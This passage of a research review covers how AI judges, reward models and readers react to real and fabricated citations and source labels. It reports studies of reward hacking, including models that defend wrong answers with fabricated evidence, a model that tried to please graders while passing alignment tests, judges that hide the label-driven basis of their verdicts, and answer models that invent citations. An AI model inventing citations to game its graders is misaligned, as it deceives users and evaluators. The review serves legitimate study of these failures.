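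All four judges gave more weight to citation diversity than the researchers did, but they differed in how they treated the citation count. Skywork's penalty for the count is by far the largest effect in the table. Skywork is the only one of the four that its developers trained specifically to judge answers, and Hou and colleagues chose it because it led a benchmark for grading answers based on retrieved documents. Training a model on Skywork's verdicts would reward citing many papers once each and discourage citing any of them twice. Training on Gemma's or Qwen's verdicts would also discourage repetition, because it usually makes the citations less diverse, but neither judge showed a significant further penalty for the count itself.

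The researchers could open the cited papers and the judges could not, which may explain some of the difference between them. It can't explain the results from a second dataset, ResearchQA, where anyone could spot the citation errors without opening a source. Each answer ended with a numbered reference list, and some answers had numbers in the text with no matching entry, or entries that the text never cited. In 169 comparisons, an increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered human experts' preference for an answer by 10.1 points, while the AI judges did not penalize them as strongly. The experts again preferred more diverse citations (+11.7) and fewer citations (−6.5).

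Hou and colleagues then ran an experiment on the judges, altering the reference list of one answer in each pair but leaving its text alone. Putting false years on the references or scrambling the words in their titles made all four judges less likely to choose that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the web addresses so that they no longer matched the titles reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for only two judges.

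The judges therefore detected some defects, but their penalties didn't match how serious the defects were. Every judge penalized wrong past years more heavily than future years, by 2.7 to 9.2 points, although a paper from the future is plainly impossible and a wrong past date is hard to detect without looking it up. The random past dates may have made the sources look old, and a judge that favors recent work would penalize them without checking anything.

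### Invented citations in released models

If graders give credit for citations they can't check, the models trained on those grades may learn to invent them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training on human feedback made a model better at convincing evaluators who were short of time, but no better at the task. Although nobody had trained it to deceive, the model learned, among other things, to defend wrong answers with selective or fabricated evidence.

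*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model in 80 environments that they knew to be open to reward hacking. The model then misbehaved in quite different settings. In 27% of episodes its reasoning showed signs of trying to please the grader, yet many standard tests rated it as well aligned as before.

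Naboulsi's own study of citations tested answer models rather than graders. Naboulsi preregistered it, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before questioning any model. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. In each field, 100 questions concerned well-known works, 100 concerned real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 had no correct citation, so any work a model cited in reply would be invented.

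Three open models answered questions from memory at four stages of training. The *base* model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference optimization trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The fourth version is the finished model. Everything after the base stage is called *post-training*. The twelve versions answered each question under four different prompts, producing 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. Software looked up each citation in legal and scholarly databases, and an AI judge with web search rechecked the ones the software couldn't confirm.

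On the obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the finished models. Adding three more versions changed these figures to 8.1% and 44.8%. The low base-model rates are weak evidence of honesty, because base models seldom cite anything. The base version of OLMo 2, one of the three models, included a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the finished version.

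Most of the rise in invented citations came during supervised fine-tuning, which multiplied the odds of one by about 10 across all the questions. After preference optimization, the odds were about 17 times the base model's, and they stayed there in the finished models. Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward model or preference votes, so rewards for citations can't have caused most of the increase directly. They could have contributed indirectly if the example answers came from other models that had learned from such rewards.

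#### Asking for citations

The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. One prompt asked a question, and another asked the same question but also requested at least two academic citations. In post-trained models, the request raised the share of answers with an invented citation from 34.2% to 73.7%. In the three original base models, it lowered the share from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing. In a fourth base model, Qwen2.5 72B, which Naboulsi added later, the share rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. The rise in post-trained models is therefore a more dependable finding than the fall in base models.

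A longer answer has more room for invented citations, so a third prompt asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources. With this prompt, post-trained models invented citations in about 45% of their answers, 28 percentage points less than when the prompt asked for citations. The gap was 13 points under the analysis Naboulsi originally registered, which did not correct for citations that the databases had wrongly confirmed, but length was not the main cause under either analysis.

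An answer counted as a failure if even one of its citations was invented, so answers with more citations had more chances to fail. In the larger set of fifteen versions, asking for citations raised the odds of an invented one 6.8 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. With the number of citations held constant, that ratio fell to 2.3. Much of the effect came from models citing more, as instructed.

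#### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi wanted to know whether models invent citations because they can't recall real ones or because training rewards answers that look well supported. If training rewards were the cause, Naboulsi predicted, post-training would increase invention most for obscure works, where a real citation exists but the model probably can't produce it, so the incentive to invent one is strongest.

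Invented citations increased at about the same rate for obscure works as for famous ones, although Naboulsi had expected a faster increase for obscure works. With twelve versions, the odds of invention grew 1.09 times as fast per stage for obscure works, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.21. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so this result alone would be weak evidence. With fifteen versions, that chance was 83% before correction for multiple tests, and the estimate fell to 0.93, slightly opposite to the prediction. Post-training made invention more common overall, but without the pattern that would have suggested rewards were the cause.

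#### A grader that sees only the surface

Naboulsi also built a simple grader to test whether a naive reward would favor the post-trained models. It used four features of an answer's citations: how many there were, whether their format was correct, and whether the author names and the venues looked plausible. It had no information on whether the cited works existed. Naboulsi trained it on 14,400 answers by the Tülu 3 models, half of them post-trained, rather than on human votes. On 3,600 pairs of answers from OLMo 2, it preferred the post-trained model's answer to the base model's 86% of the time.

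Nearly all of that preference came from the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, the grader chose the post-trained answer only 52% of the time, counting ties as half. Only 48 of those 904 pairs had a winner, and the rest were ties. Plausible names and correct formatting added almost nothing. The 86% therefore shows that a grader that counts citations will prefer models that cite a lot, including those that invent their citations. It doesn't show that convincing fakes fooled the grader, or that any developer's reward model works this way.

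#### How far to trust the numbers

Naboulsi checked 150 citations by hand, with no second checker, and found that about a fifth of those labeled as invented were real. The AI judge became stricter partway through the work, for unknown reasons. Naboulsi found no sign that this affected one stage of training more than another, so the differences between stages are more reliable than the percentages. The judge never returned the verdict that a real work failed to support the claim, so the study measured only whether cited works exist. The models were fairly small (8 to 72 billion parameters) and had no search tools, so the rates don't carry over to the strongest current systems.

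The last experiment examined the internal activations of the smallest model, Tülu 3 8B. A simple classifier using these activations distinguished invented citations from real ones on questions it had not seen, scoring 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. Wen and colleagues had similarly found that a detector for deliberately trained deception did not work on deception that arises unintentionally. The difference in activations could help detect invented citations, but it doesn't establish that the model knows it is inventing them.

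### From votes to rewards

If a reward model learned the voting pattern on Search Arena exactly, it would score an answer 0.29 points higher for a one-unit lead in supporting citations and 0.27 points higher for the same lead in irrelevant citations. Training on these scores would therefore barely favor a page that supports the claim over a page on a related topic, which takes less work to find.

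Votes from careful researchers would not fully solve the problem. Voters who open the sources can reward citations that support the answer, but a reward model that reads only the answer can't check the sources. Suppose voters give an answer one point for each supporting citation and subtract one for each irrelevant one, and 80% of the citations in the training data are supporting. If the two kinds look alike, the reward model can do no better than give every citation the average score, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. It will still give 0.6 points per citation after the answer model has learned to add irrelevant ones. To make use of careful votes, the grader would therefore need to be able to check the sources, or at least bad citations would need to look different from good ones in the text.

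None of these studies trained a reward model on the votes and then tested whether it had picked up such a habit. The regressions show correlations, and citations may go with winning because better-researched answers have more of them. A reward model could learn that correlation, but developers combine votes from many places and can adjust for length or citations, as LMSYS did in its rankings. Skywork was trained as a reward model and strongly penalized extra citations, so we shouldn't assume that reward models share the public's taste. A direct test would add false references to an answer and check whether the grader's score goes up.

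The behavior of released models can't settle the question either. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model that is asked for two citations and can't look any up will invent them, whether or not a reward ever favored citations. Naboulsi accepts that this could explain the results. The prompt that asked for a long answer rules out length as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out instruction-following. To separate instruction-following from reward, researchers would have to change the reward itself. For example, they could train two copies of the same model on the same questions, one with a grader that gives credit for unchecked citations and the other with a grader that ignores them. If only the first copy learned to invent more citations, the reward would be the cause.

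## Tests that add false references to the answers being graded

Adding an invented reference to a finished answer tests whether the citation itself changes a grader's score. The reference supports nothing, so a sound grader should not raise the score because of it. *Authority bias* is a grader's tendency to score an answer higher because it cites an authority or reference that adds no real support.

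Most of these experiments tested AI judges, and the early results conflict. In 2024, one group found that a single invented reference often changed the verdict, while another found that adding many references to answers cut a model's score roughly in half.

### How the test works

A researcher shows a judge two answers to a question and records which one it picks. The researcher then adds an invented book reference, link or quotation to one of the answers, usually the weaker, and has the judge pick again. Nothing else in the text changes. The *robustness rate* is the share of verdicts that stay the same.

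Judges also change some verdicts when the answers are unchanged, because they generate text partly at random. A careful study therefore repeats the original comparison too, and reports how often the verdict stays the same, which is called the *consistency rate*. If 90% of verdicts stay the same when the comparison is simply repeated, and 80% stay the same when an invented reference is added, the reference accounts for a drop of about 10 percentage points.

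That gap depends on both the judge and how close the two answers were. If an invented reference adds half a point on the Bradley-Terry scale, an answer that trails by 0.2 points goes from a 45% to a 57% chance of winning, enough to reverse the likely verdict. An answer that trails by 2 points goes from 12% to 18% and still usually loses. A test built from pairs of very unequal answers can therefore miss a bias that matters in training, where a grader often compares several similar answers from the same model.

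Answer models do produce references like these. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared four pairs of older and newer models, and in every pair the newer model gave more fabricated references per response. The share of references that were fake roughly doubled for DeepSeek, from 10.2% to 20.1%, but fell from 22.2% to 14.7% for the largest Qwen model. The number of fakes rose even there because the newer models cited far more. The paper suggests that this is because developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, and the models keep citing when they have no search tool.

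### Invented books, links and quotations

Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues ran an early test in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024). It showed that fabricated citations could make AI judges less accurate, according to *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Ye and colleagues followed Chen's method to test three kinds of reference on six judges.

The researchers used 150 pairs of answers from public preference datasets, which cover topics such as coding, truthfulness and role-play. GPT-4 Turbo filled in a template for each kind of reference. An invented book had an author's surname and initial, a year between 1990 and 2024, a title containing keywords from the question, and a page number. An invented link combined similar keywords into a plausible address. An invented "quotation" had the name of a famous politician or scientist, a year, and a note that the person had been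 speaking in an interview on the topic. This implied that the person had said what was in the answer, although no words were quoted.

The researchers put the reference in parentheses at the end of one answer. The judge's instructions closely followed the MT-Bench prompt, and the judge had to choose one answer, with no ties allowed. The table averages results across the three kinds of reference. The consistency rates are for the dataset the 150 pairs came from.

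| Judge | Same verdict, nothing changed | Same verdict, reference added | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

With only 150 pairs, the differences for the last two judges could be due to chance. The references had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo, but it also reversed about one verdict in seven when nothing had changed. Links had the least effect on all six judges. GPT-4o, for example, kept 81.3% of its verdicts after an invented link and 74.7% after an invented quotation. Ye and colleagues suggest that links matter less because they are short and models are exposed to so many of them.

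The robustness rate also doesn't show which way a judgment changed. It falls by the same amount whether a judge marks an answer down because its reference looks suspicious or up because the reference looks impressive. Ye and colleagues interpret the changes as authority bias, partly because the judges' explanations openly favored answers with citations.

Ye and colleagues' worked example is less convincing than their averages. The question was how extreme poverty had changed in recent decades, and both answers correctly said that it had decreased. GPT-3.5 Turbo first preferred the answer that explained why many people get this wrong. It switched after the researchers added an invented link to the other answer, which already quoted World Bank figures. Its explanation praised those figures, which had been there both times, and did not mention the link, although Ye and colleagues say that it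 cited the fake reference to justify the switch. This judge also changed about 9% of its verdicts when nothing had changed, so a single reversal is weak evidence.

### References that lowered the score

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked whether a developer could exploit authority bias to raise a model's benchmark score. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, in which an AI judge (here GPT-4o-mini) compares a model's answers to 500 difficult prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. The score is the model's win rate.

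In the first attempt, the researchers sorted the prompts into 11 broad subjects, such as web development and cybersecurity, and collected real academic papers, official documentation and trusted tutorials for each. They added the references for a subject to the end of every answer on it, whether or not they were relevant. The score fell by 49%, so a model that had been winning 40% of its comparisons would have won about 20%.

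In a second, subtler attempt, the researchers collected GPT-4's own answers to the questions, chose five to seven references related to each answer, and spread them through the text in a formal academic style. They hoped these references would look less out of place because they matched what a strong model would say. The score still fell by 48%. In many cases, the judge called the citations "unnecessary" and gave them as a reason for marking the answer down.

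Feuer and colleagues conclude that AI judges are robust to common tricks like this. The tricks did fail, but the judge penalized the useless references heavily, much like the grader that distrusts every source. If it had given them no weight, the score would have stayed about the same. In another test in the same paper, making one important fact in each answer wrong lowered the score by only 13%. That test used the same judge but a different answer model, so the comparison is rough. Even so, a judge that penalizes useless references more than a factual error has not learned to weigh evidence.

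### Why the results may conflict

The two experiments differed in several ways, the simplest being the number of references added. Ye and colleagues added one short reference in parentheses, which can pass as a normal part of an answer. Feuer and colleagues added a whole list or scattered several references through the text. A judge could reward one reference and penalize seven without being inconsistent, just as the researchers on SciArena liked varied citations but disliked a high number of them.

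The references also suited some questions better than others. Many of the Arena-Hard-Auto prompts are about programming, and few people who ask for a script want references with it. References fit more naturally in an answer about world poverty.

The judges' instructions could matter just as much. Ye and colleagues told their judges to consider depth and level of detail, and a reference might look like extra detail. Under the standard Arena-Hard-Auto prompt, answers should be concise, defined as not "verbose or excessive". For some of their experiments, Feuer and colleagues wrote a modified version that instructs the judge to penalize unnecessary details. A judge that objects to unnecessary references is following its instructions under either prompt.

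Arena-Hard-Auto's standard prompt also has the judge write its own answer before reading the others, which might make the judge less dependent on outside cues. This is probably not the main explanation, because Feuer and colleagues found that removing that step barely changed judgments in general.

Whether the references were real or invented probably mattered little, because none of these judges could look anything up. The choice of judge may have mattered more. Ye and colleagues tested GPT-4o but not GPT-4o-mini, and their six judges differed widely from one another. Neither study changed these features one at a time, so the conflict remains unresolved. A fairly simple experiment could resolve much of it by giving the same judge the same answers with either one reference or seven, under both sets of instructions.

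### Judges from 2026

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. Each question came with a right answer and a wrong one. A language model rewrote the wrong answer to include scholarly jargon, names of institutions and fabricated citations, like a 2025 study by a Dr. Smith at MIT. The judge had to pick the better answer, so guessing would be right half the time.

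| Judge | Standard prompt | Warned about authority cues | Asked to review its verdict for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

With the standard prompt, Gemma did no better than guessing. Of the seven biases that Yin and colleagues tested, all three judges scored lowest on this one.

The paper doesn't report the judges' accuracy before the rewriting, so the table alone can't show how much the citations reduced it. A companion test provides a rough baseline. It also used TruthfulQA questions, but made the wrong answers sound certain and the right ones hesitant, without adding references. The judges were right 92 to 99% of the time, so they probably knew most of the answers. The fall to between 51 and 79% in the test with citations can't be due to the citations alone, however, because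 the wrong answers also gained jargon and the rewriting was meant to make the right answers less appealing.

A warning in the prompt helped every judge, and it helped more than asking the judge to review its verdict afterward. Of the 106 cases Claude Opus 4.6 judged wrongly under the standard prompt, the warning corrected 62 and the review corrected 28. In a typical failed review, the judge identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar failure to apply knowledge in models acting as readers.

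The warning may have helped by making the judges distrust all references, not just false ones. In this test, the answer with citations was always wrong, so a judge could have scored 100% by rejecting every answer that cited anything. The test included no pairs in which the right answer had a genuine citation, so it can't show whether the warned judges had learned to discount only bad references.

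### What reward models do

Few direct tests of this kind exist for reward models. Chen, Ye, Feuer and Yin all tested AI judges, and the grader that Naboulsi trained on surface features was only a demonstration. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces the main exception, RewardHackBench, and also proposes a way of editing reward models to make them harder to fool.

RewardHackBench has 1,203 matched pairs in 13 subcategories. Each pair contains a good answer, called gold, and a "hacked" answer with one deliberate flaw. For the 784 pairs that concern law, policy and compliance, two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and gold answers, GPT-5-mini produced the hacked versions, and three law students reviewed the results under attorney supervision. In these pairs, the hacked answer has on average 1.01 times as many words as the gold one, so length should do little to reveal which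 answer is hacked. The other 419 pairs come from an existing test of instruction-following.

Three of the subcategories involve false or empty authority:

- **A1, Made-up Sources.** The hacked answer cites court cases or statutes that don't exist.
- **A2, Legalese Padding.** It adds legal jargon or Latin maxims without adding substance.
- **A3, Citation Inflation.** It adds citations that don't support the point, including famous cases from unrelated areas of law.

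Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models and reported how often each gave the gold answer the higher score. A model that scored at random would be right 50% of the time.

| Reward model | Parameters | A1: made-up sources | A2: legalese | A3: unsupportive citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 33.9% | 87.0% | 46.3% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8B | 93.5% | 81.2% | 95.5% |
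| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 43.5% | 66.7% | 53.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 85.5% | 84.1% | 65.7% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 90.3% | 85.5% | 76.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 85.5% | 60.9% | 71.6% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8B | 83.9% | 84.1% | 76.1% |
| InternLM2-reward | 20B | 98.4% | 75.4% | 79.1% |

On made-up sources, the eight models scored between 34% and 98%. Six usually preferred the answer without the fake cases, while the smallest model usually preferred the answer with them. GRM-Llama-3.2 also scored below 50%, but the percentages imply that A1 had only 62 test pairs, so its result is compatible with guessing.

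Neither size nor developer predicts the result well. The 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 model did better than the 20-billion-parameter version on unsupportive citations, and the three Skywork models' scores on made-up sources range from 34% to 85%. Five of the eight models did worse on unsupportive citations than on made-up ones. Unsupportive citations are also a more realistic failure for an answer model that can search, since it can easily find a real case on a related subject.

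#### One pair in detail

In one question, a tenant with unreliable heating and recurring mold puts a month's rent in escrow instead of paying it and then faces eviction. The question is what defenses and remedies the tenant has, what steps the tenant should take, and what factors courts will consider. The gold answer, which cites no cases, covers the main defenses and then gives practical steps, such as filing a response on time, attending hearings and seeking legal aid.

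The hacked answer makes most of the same legal points but adds a case called *Garcia v. Evergreen Props.*, which it attributes to a Pennsylvania court, and a section of the California Civil Code. The question doesn't name a state, and even a reader who couldn't look up either source might wonder why the answer cites law from two states. These citations replace most of the practical steps, including filing a response and attending hearings.

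The two answers therefore differ in more than their citations. A reward model could score the gold answer higher because it is more complete, even if the model did not detect that the case is fake. If many of the A1 pairs are like this one, the high scores in the table overstate how well reward models resist fake sources. To isolate the effect of the citation, the researchers would have to add the fake case without changing anything else, which would make that answer longer.

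The paired answers are also less equal in length than they appear. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and a legal citation contains many of them. In 18 of the A1 pairs, the hacked answer was about 44 tokens longer for the smallest Skywork model and about 36 longer for GRM-Llama-3.2. A reward model that favors long answers might have preferred the hacked ones for their length. These two models also had the lowest A1 scores, although the others were given nearly the same text and mostly chose correctly.

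The benchmark does not show how these preferences would affect training, because Liu and colleagues did not train an answer model on any of the scores. A preference for made-up sources in a third of cases might have little effect, or an answer model might learn to exploit those cases. The results are also limited to eight fairly small open models and to false legal references.

### When a citation makes a model doubt the truth

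AuthorityBench is much larger, but it tests models on answering prompts rather than grading answers. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built its 220,564 prompts from about 110,000 claims in general knowledge, science, law and medicine, half of them true and half false. They paired true and false claims with both real and fabricated citations, and also tested the claims without a citation. Three small models answered all the prompts, and four others, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, answered a balanced sample of 15,000.

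The outcome measure is the hallucination rate, in a narrower sense than usual. An AI judge, Qwen3-8B, received each model's reply with the correct label for the claim and marked whether the reply was a hallucination. The researchers interpret a hallucination about a true claim as denying a fact, and one about a false claim as agreeing with the falsehood. The measure doesn't count invented citations in the models' own replies.

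Fabricated citations raised the hallucination rate on true claims in all seven models.

| Model | True claims, no citation | True claims, fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% |

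In Khurana and colleagues' figures, this combination led to the most mistakes in five of the seven models. The other two, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2, made more mistakes on false claims with no citation (42.2% and 19.4%), although the researchers call this combination the worst in every model.

The researchers describe the effect as deference to authority, but the results don't fit that description. Each prompt presents the citation as support for the claim, so a model that deferred to it should accept more claims, making fewer mistakes on true ones and more on false ones. No model showed this pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, fabricated citations raised errors on true claims and lowered them on false claims, by about 14 points in Llama's case. These models seem to have treated a citation as a reason to reject the claim, which would explain why the largest increases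 in errors are on true claims. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more mistakes on both true and false claims, so for them the citation may simply have been a distraction.

Some of the suspicion may have been reasonable. The most harmful format was generally a citation at the start, such as "According to [source]". If the source never made the claim, that sentence is false even when the claim is true. A model that said it could not confirm the study might then have been labeled as hallucinating, since the judge returned only yes or no and could not check whether sources existed. A bare author's name and year, which doesn't assert what a source said, was the safest format in six of the seven models.

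Many of the citations were also plainly out of place. The researchers took half of them from a different field than the claim, and the real citations for general-knowledge claims all came from science, medicine or law. For legal claims, DeepSeek V3.2's hallucination rate was 7.0% with legal citations and 35.7% with citations from other fields. General knowledge was the most vulnerable field, with rates of about 77% for Llama and Claude Haiku 4.5 when a true claim had a fabricated citation. This may be because an everyday fact with a journal reference looks like a trick question. Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, which may be partly because many of those citations had nothing to do with the claim.

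The models reacted to the presence of a citation and how well it fit the claim, but the prestige of the publication made almost no difference. The researchers divided 480 journals and other outlets into four tiers. The hallucination rates for fabricated citations differed by no more than 3.7 points between tiers in any model, and they didn't rise or fall steadily with prestige.

A grader might react in the same way and mark down a correct answer because it includes an odd reference. AuthorityBench can't show whether this happens, because none of the seven models had to score or compare answers. Yin and colleagues attached invented citations only to wrong answers, so a grader that distrusted the citation would be led to the right verdict. Ye and colleagues' procedure could add a reference to either answer, but their rates don't separate the two cases.

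## Tests that change only the source of a text

Adding a reference to an answer changes its wording and length as well as its apparent support. A cleaner test keeps the text the same and changes only the information the model gets about its source, so style and argument can't explain a change in judgment. Some researchers have run this test on AI judges, but more have run it on models acting as readers, which had to decide what was true or which article to recommend. None of the studies below tested a reward model.

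### Labels on the answers that AI judges compare

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions from a Reddit forum and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people. Below each pair, the researchers added invented labels that attributed each text to a human, a human expert in the field, a large language model or an unknown source. Each model picked the better text and gave a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the two labels and asked again.

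The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the first answer listed for each Reddit question. The shift is the difference in this rate between the two ways of assigning the labels.

| Labels | First answer has the label on the left | Labels swapped | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, unknown | 62% | 44% | 18 |
| Human, unknown | 54% | 47% | 7 |
| Human, AI | 45% | 41% | 4 |
| AI, unknown | 43% | 39% | 4 |

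The researchers infer a ranking of sources from most to least favored: expert, human, AI and unknown. Some steps in the ranking are weakly supported. The researchers never compared the expert label with the human one directly, and they report the expert result for only one judge on one set of questions. A shift of 4 points is a net change of four verdicts in 100. Even if no other verdicts changed, all four would go the same way by chance one time in eight. The overall pattern is more convincing because every comparison went in the same direction for both judges and both kinds of text.

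*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with six judges and added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. On the Reddit questions, the human label had a 6- or 7-point advantage over the AI label for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3 and Llama 3. Most of the shifts were larger on the stories.

| Judge (stories) | Human over AI | Educated over uneducated | Reasons that mention education |
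|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 19 | 3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 46 | 5.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 35 | 6.5% |

These judges are all fairly old, and newer ones may behave differently. People share at least one of these habits. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately? (2026)* cites a finding that human and AI judges both trusted identical text more when it was labeled as written by a human.

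#### What the judges gave as reasons

In the 2025 experiments, neither judge mentioned a label in any of its reasons. In the 2026 experiments, no judge mentioned the human, AI or unknown labels in more than 2% of its reasons. The judges instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, although these stayed the same when the verdict changed.

On the Reddit questions, education labels appeared in 76% of Qwen3's reasons and 58% of Gemma's. On the stories, they appeared in only 13% of Qwen3's reasons, even though swapping them shifted its choices by 74 points. The reasons could also overstate a label's effect. The author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3's reasons on the Reddit questions, but swapping that label shifted its choices by only 3 points.

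The prompt asked for a brief explanation of why the chosen answer was better, so a judge would naturally describe the answer, and omitting the label doesn't prove concealment. But a developer who looked for bias by reading these explanations would still miss most of it, so swapping the labels is a better check.

These labels also describe the author of the whole answer. The answers a grader scores in training often all come from one model, and the sources that matter are the ones each answer cites. None of these experiments ran the closest test of discounting in a grader, which would be to change the name of a source cited in an answer and measure the effect on the answer's score.

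### Political statements and the author's nationality

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 192,000 ratings. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as pandemic lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. All four then rated their agreement with every statement under ten conditions. One condition gave no source, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from a particular country, an unspecified AI model or one of the four models.

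With no source named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and evaluator. Naming a source greatly reduced or eliminated this agreement for some statements, but the averages changed less than the University of Zurich's news release about the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, suggests. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's agreement by about 6 points overall, the largest such drop among the four models. On international politics, the drop was 24 points for DeepSeek, 14 for Grok 2 and 3 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 5 points was not statistically significant. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more when the supposed author was Chinese.

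The most extreme case was a statement in favor of Taiwan's independence. DeepSeek gave it 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". It openly cited the source as its reason, saying that someone from China should support the One-China principle. If the label has any value as evidence here, DeepSeek applied it backward, because a person who argues against the position others expect of them deserves more attention. But these were political positions, the rating measured agreement, and there was no record of accuracy that could have justified any discount.

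The university's news release recommends running an evaluation twice, with and without the source label. This would show how much the label changes the rating, but a developer would still have to decide which rating to use.

### Readers that rank institutions above individuals

Whether a source deserves a discount is a clearer question when the text states a fact. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or event, such as someone's date of birth. The models had to choose between the two values. Since everything was fictional, they could not rely on memory. The researchers compared the probability a model gave to one answer before and after they named the sources:

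source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

A positive result means A's source raised A's probability more than B's source raised B's. The models generally ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All the models also favored newspapers with higher circulation and social media users with more followers, but an academic title made little difference.

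As with the judges' written reasons, a model's answers about sources could differ from its choices. The researchers also asked each model directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model favored the same source both ways, but significantly more strongly when asked directly. In 38, it significantly favored one source when asked directly and the other when choosing between facts.

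#### Repetition reverses the ranking

The researchers then showed the models the government's table once and the same conflicting table from the same social media user twice. The repetition added no evidence, but all 13 models now favored the user's version, with an average change of 30 points. When two different users appeared as joint sources of a single table, the average change was only 6 points, and the models still favored the government's version.

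These models responded much more to how often the text appeared than to how many people asserted it. A sound judge would do nearly the opposite, since only a second user could have added independent evidence. A search tool that returned several copies of one false post could therefore mislead the models even if they ranked the post's author last.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition reduced the problem but usually did not restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore retrained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, using the unmodified model as its teacher. The training loss was

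L = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. In both terms, the teacher saw the tables without repetition. The student thus learned to answer a repeated table as the teacher would have answered a single one.

The retraining, combined with a prompt about credibility, worked on kinds of sources the student had not seen in training. In comparisons between a text from a government source and one with no source, the effect of repetition fell 79%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The preference for the government source also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

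The method removes an error about repetition, but it doesn't teach the model which sources are accurate. The model copies the teacher's ranking of sources, including any mistakes. The method also brought the effect of two users with separate tables closer to that of two users sharing one, which would be a loss if the two had investigated independently. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but they don't present the ranking as correct. They note that lobbyists can capture an institution and that a marginalized individual may know more than the official account reports.

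### Real newspapers and journals

Tests with real sources can show how closely a model's preferences match a source's reputation, which invented sources don't have. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*) asked twelve models to choose between texts with the same meaning attributed to different outlets, journals or shops. The models acted as recommenders, for instance by choosing papers for a seminar. Some preferences fitted the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health but 19% when they were about computer vision.

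In a test with real news, models chose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on each of 3,855 events. Moving the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which ones the models picked. Telling the models not to favor any source had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

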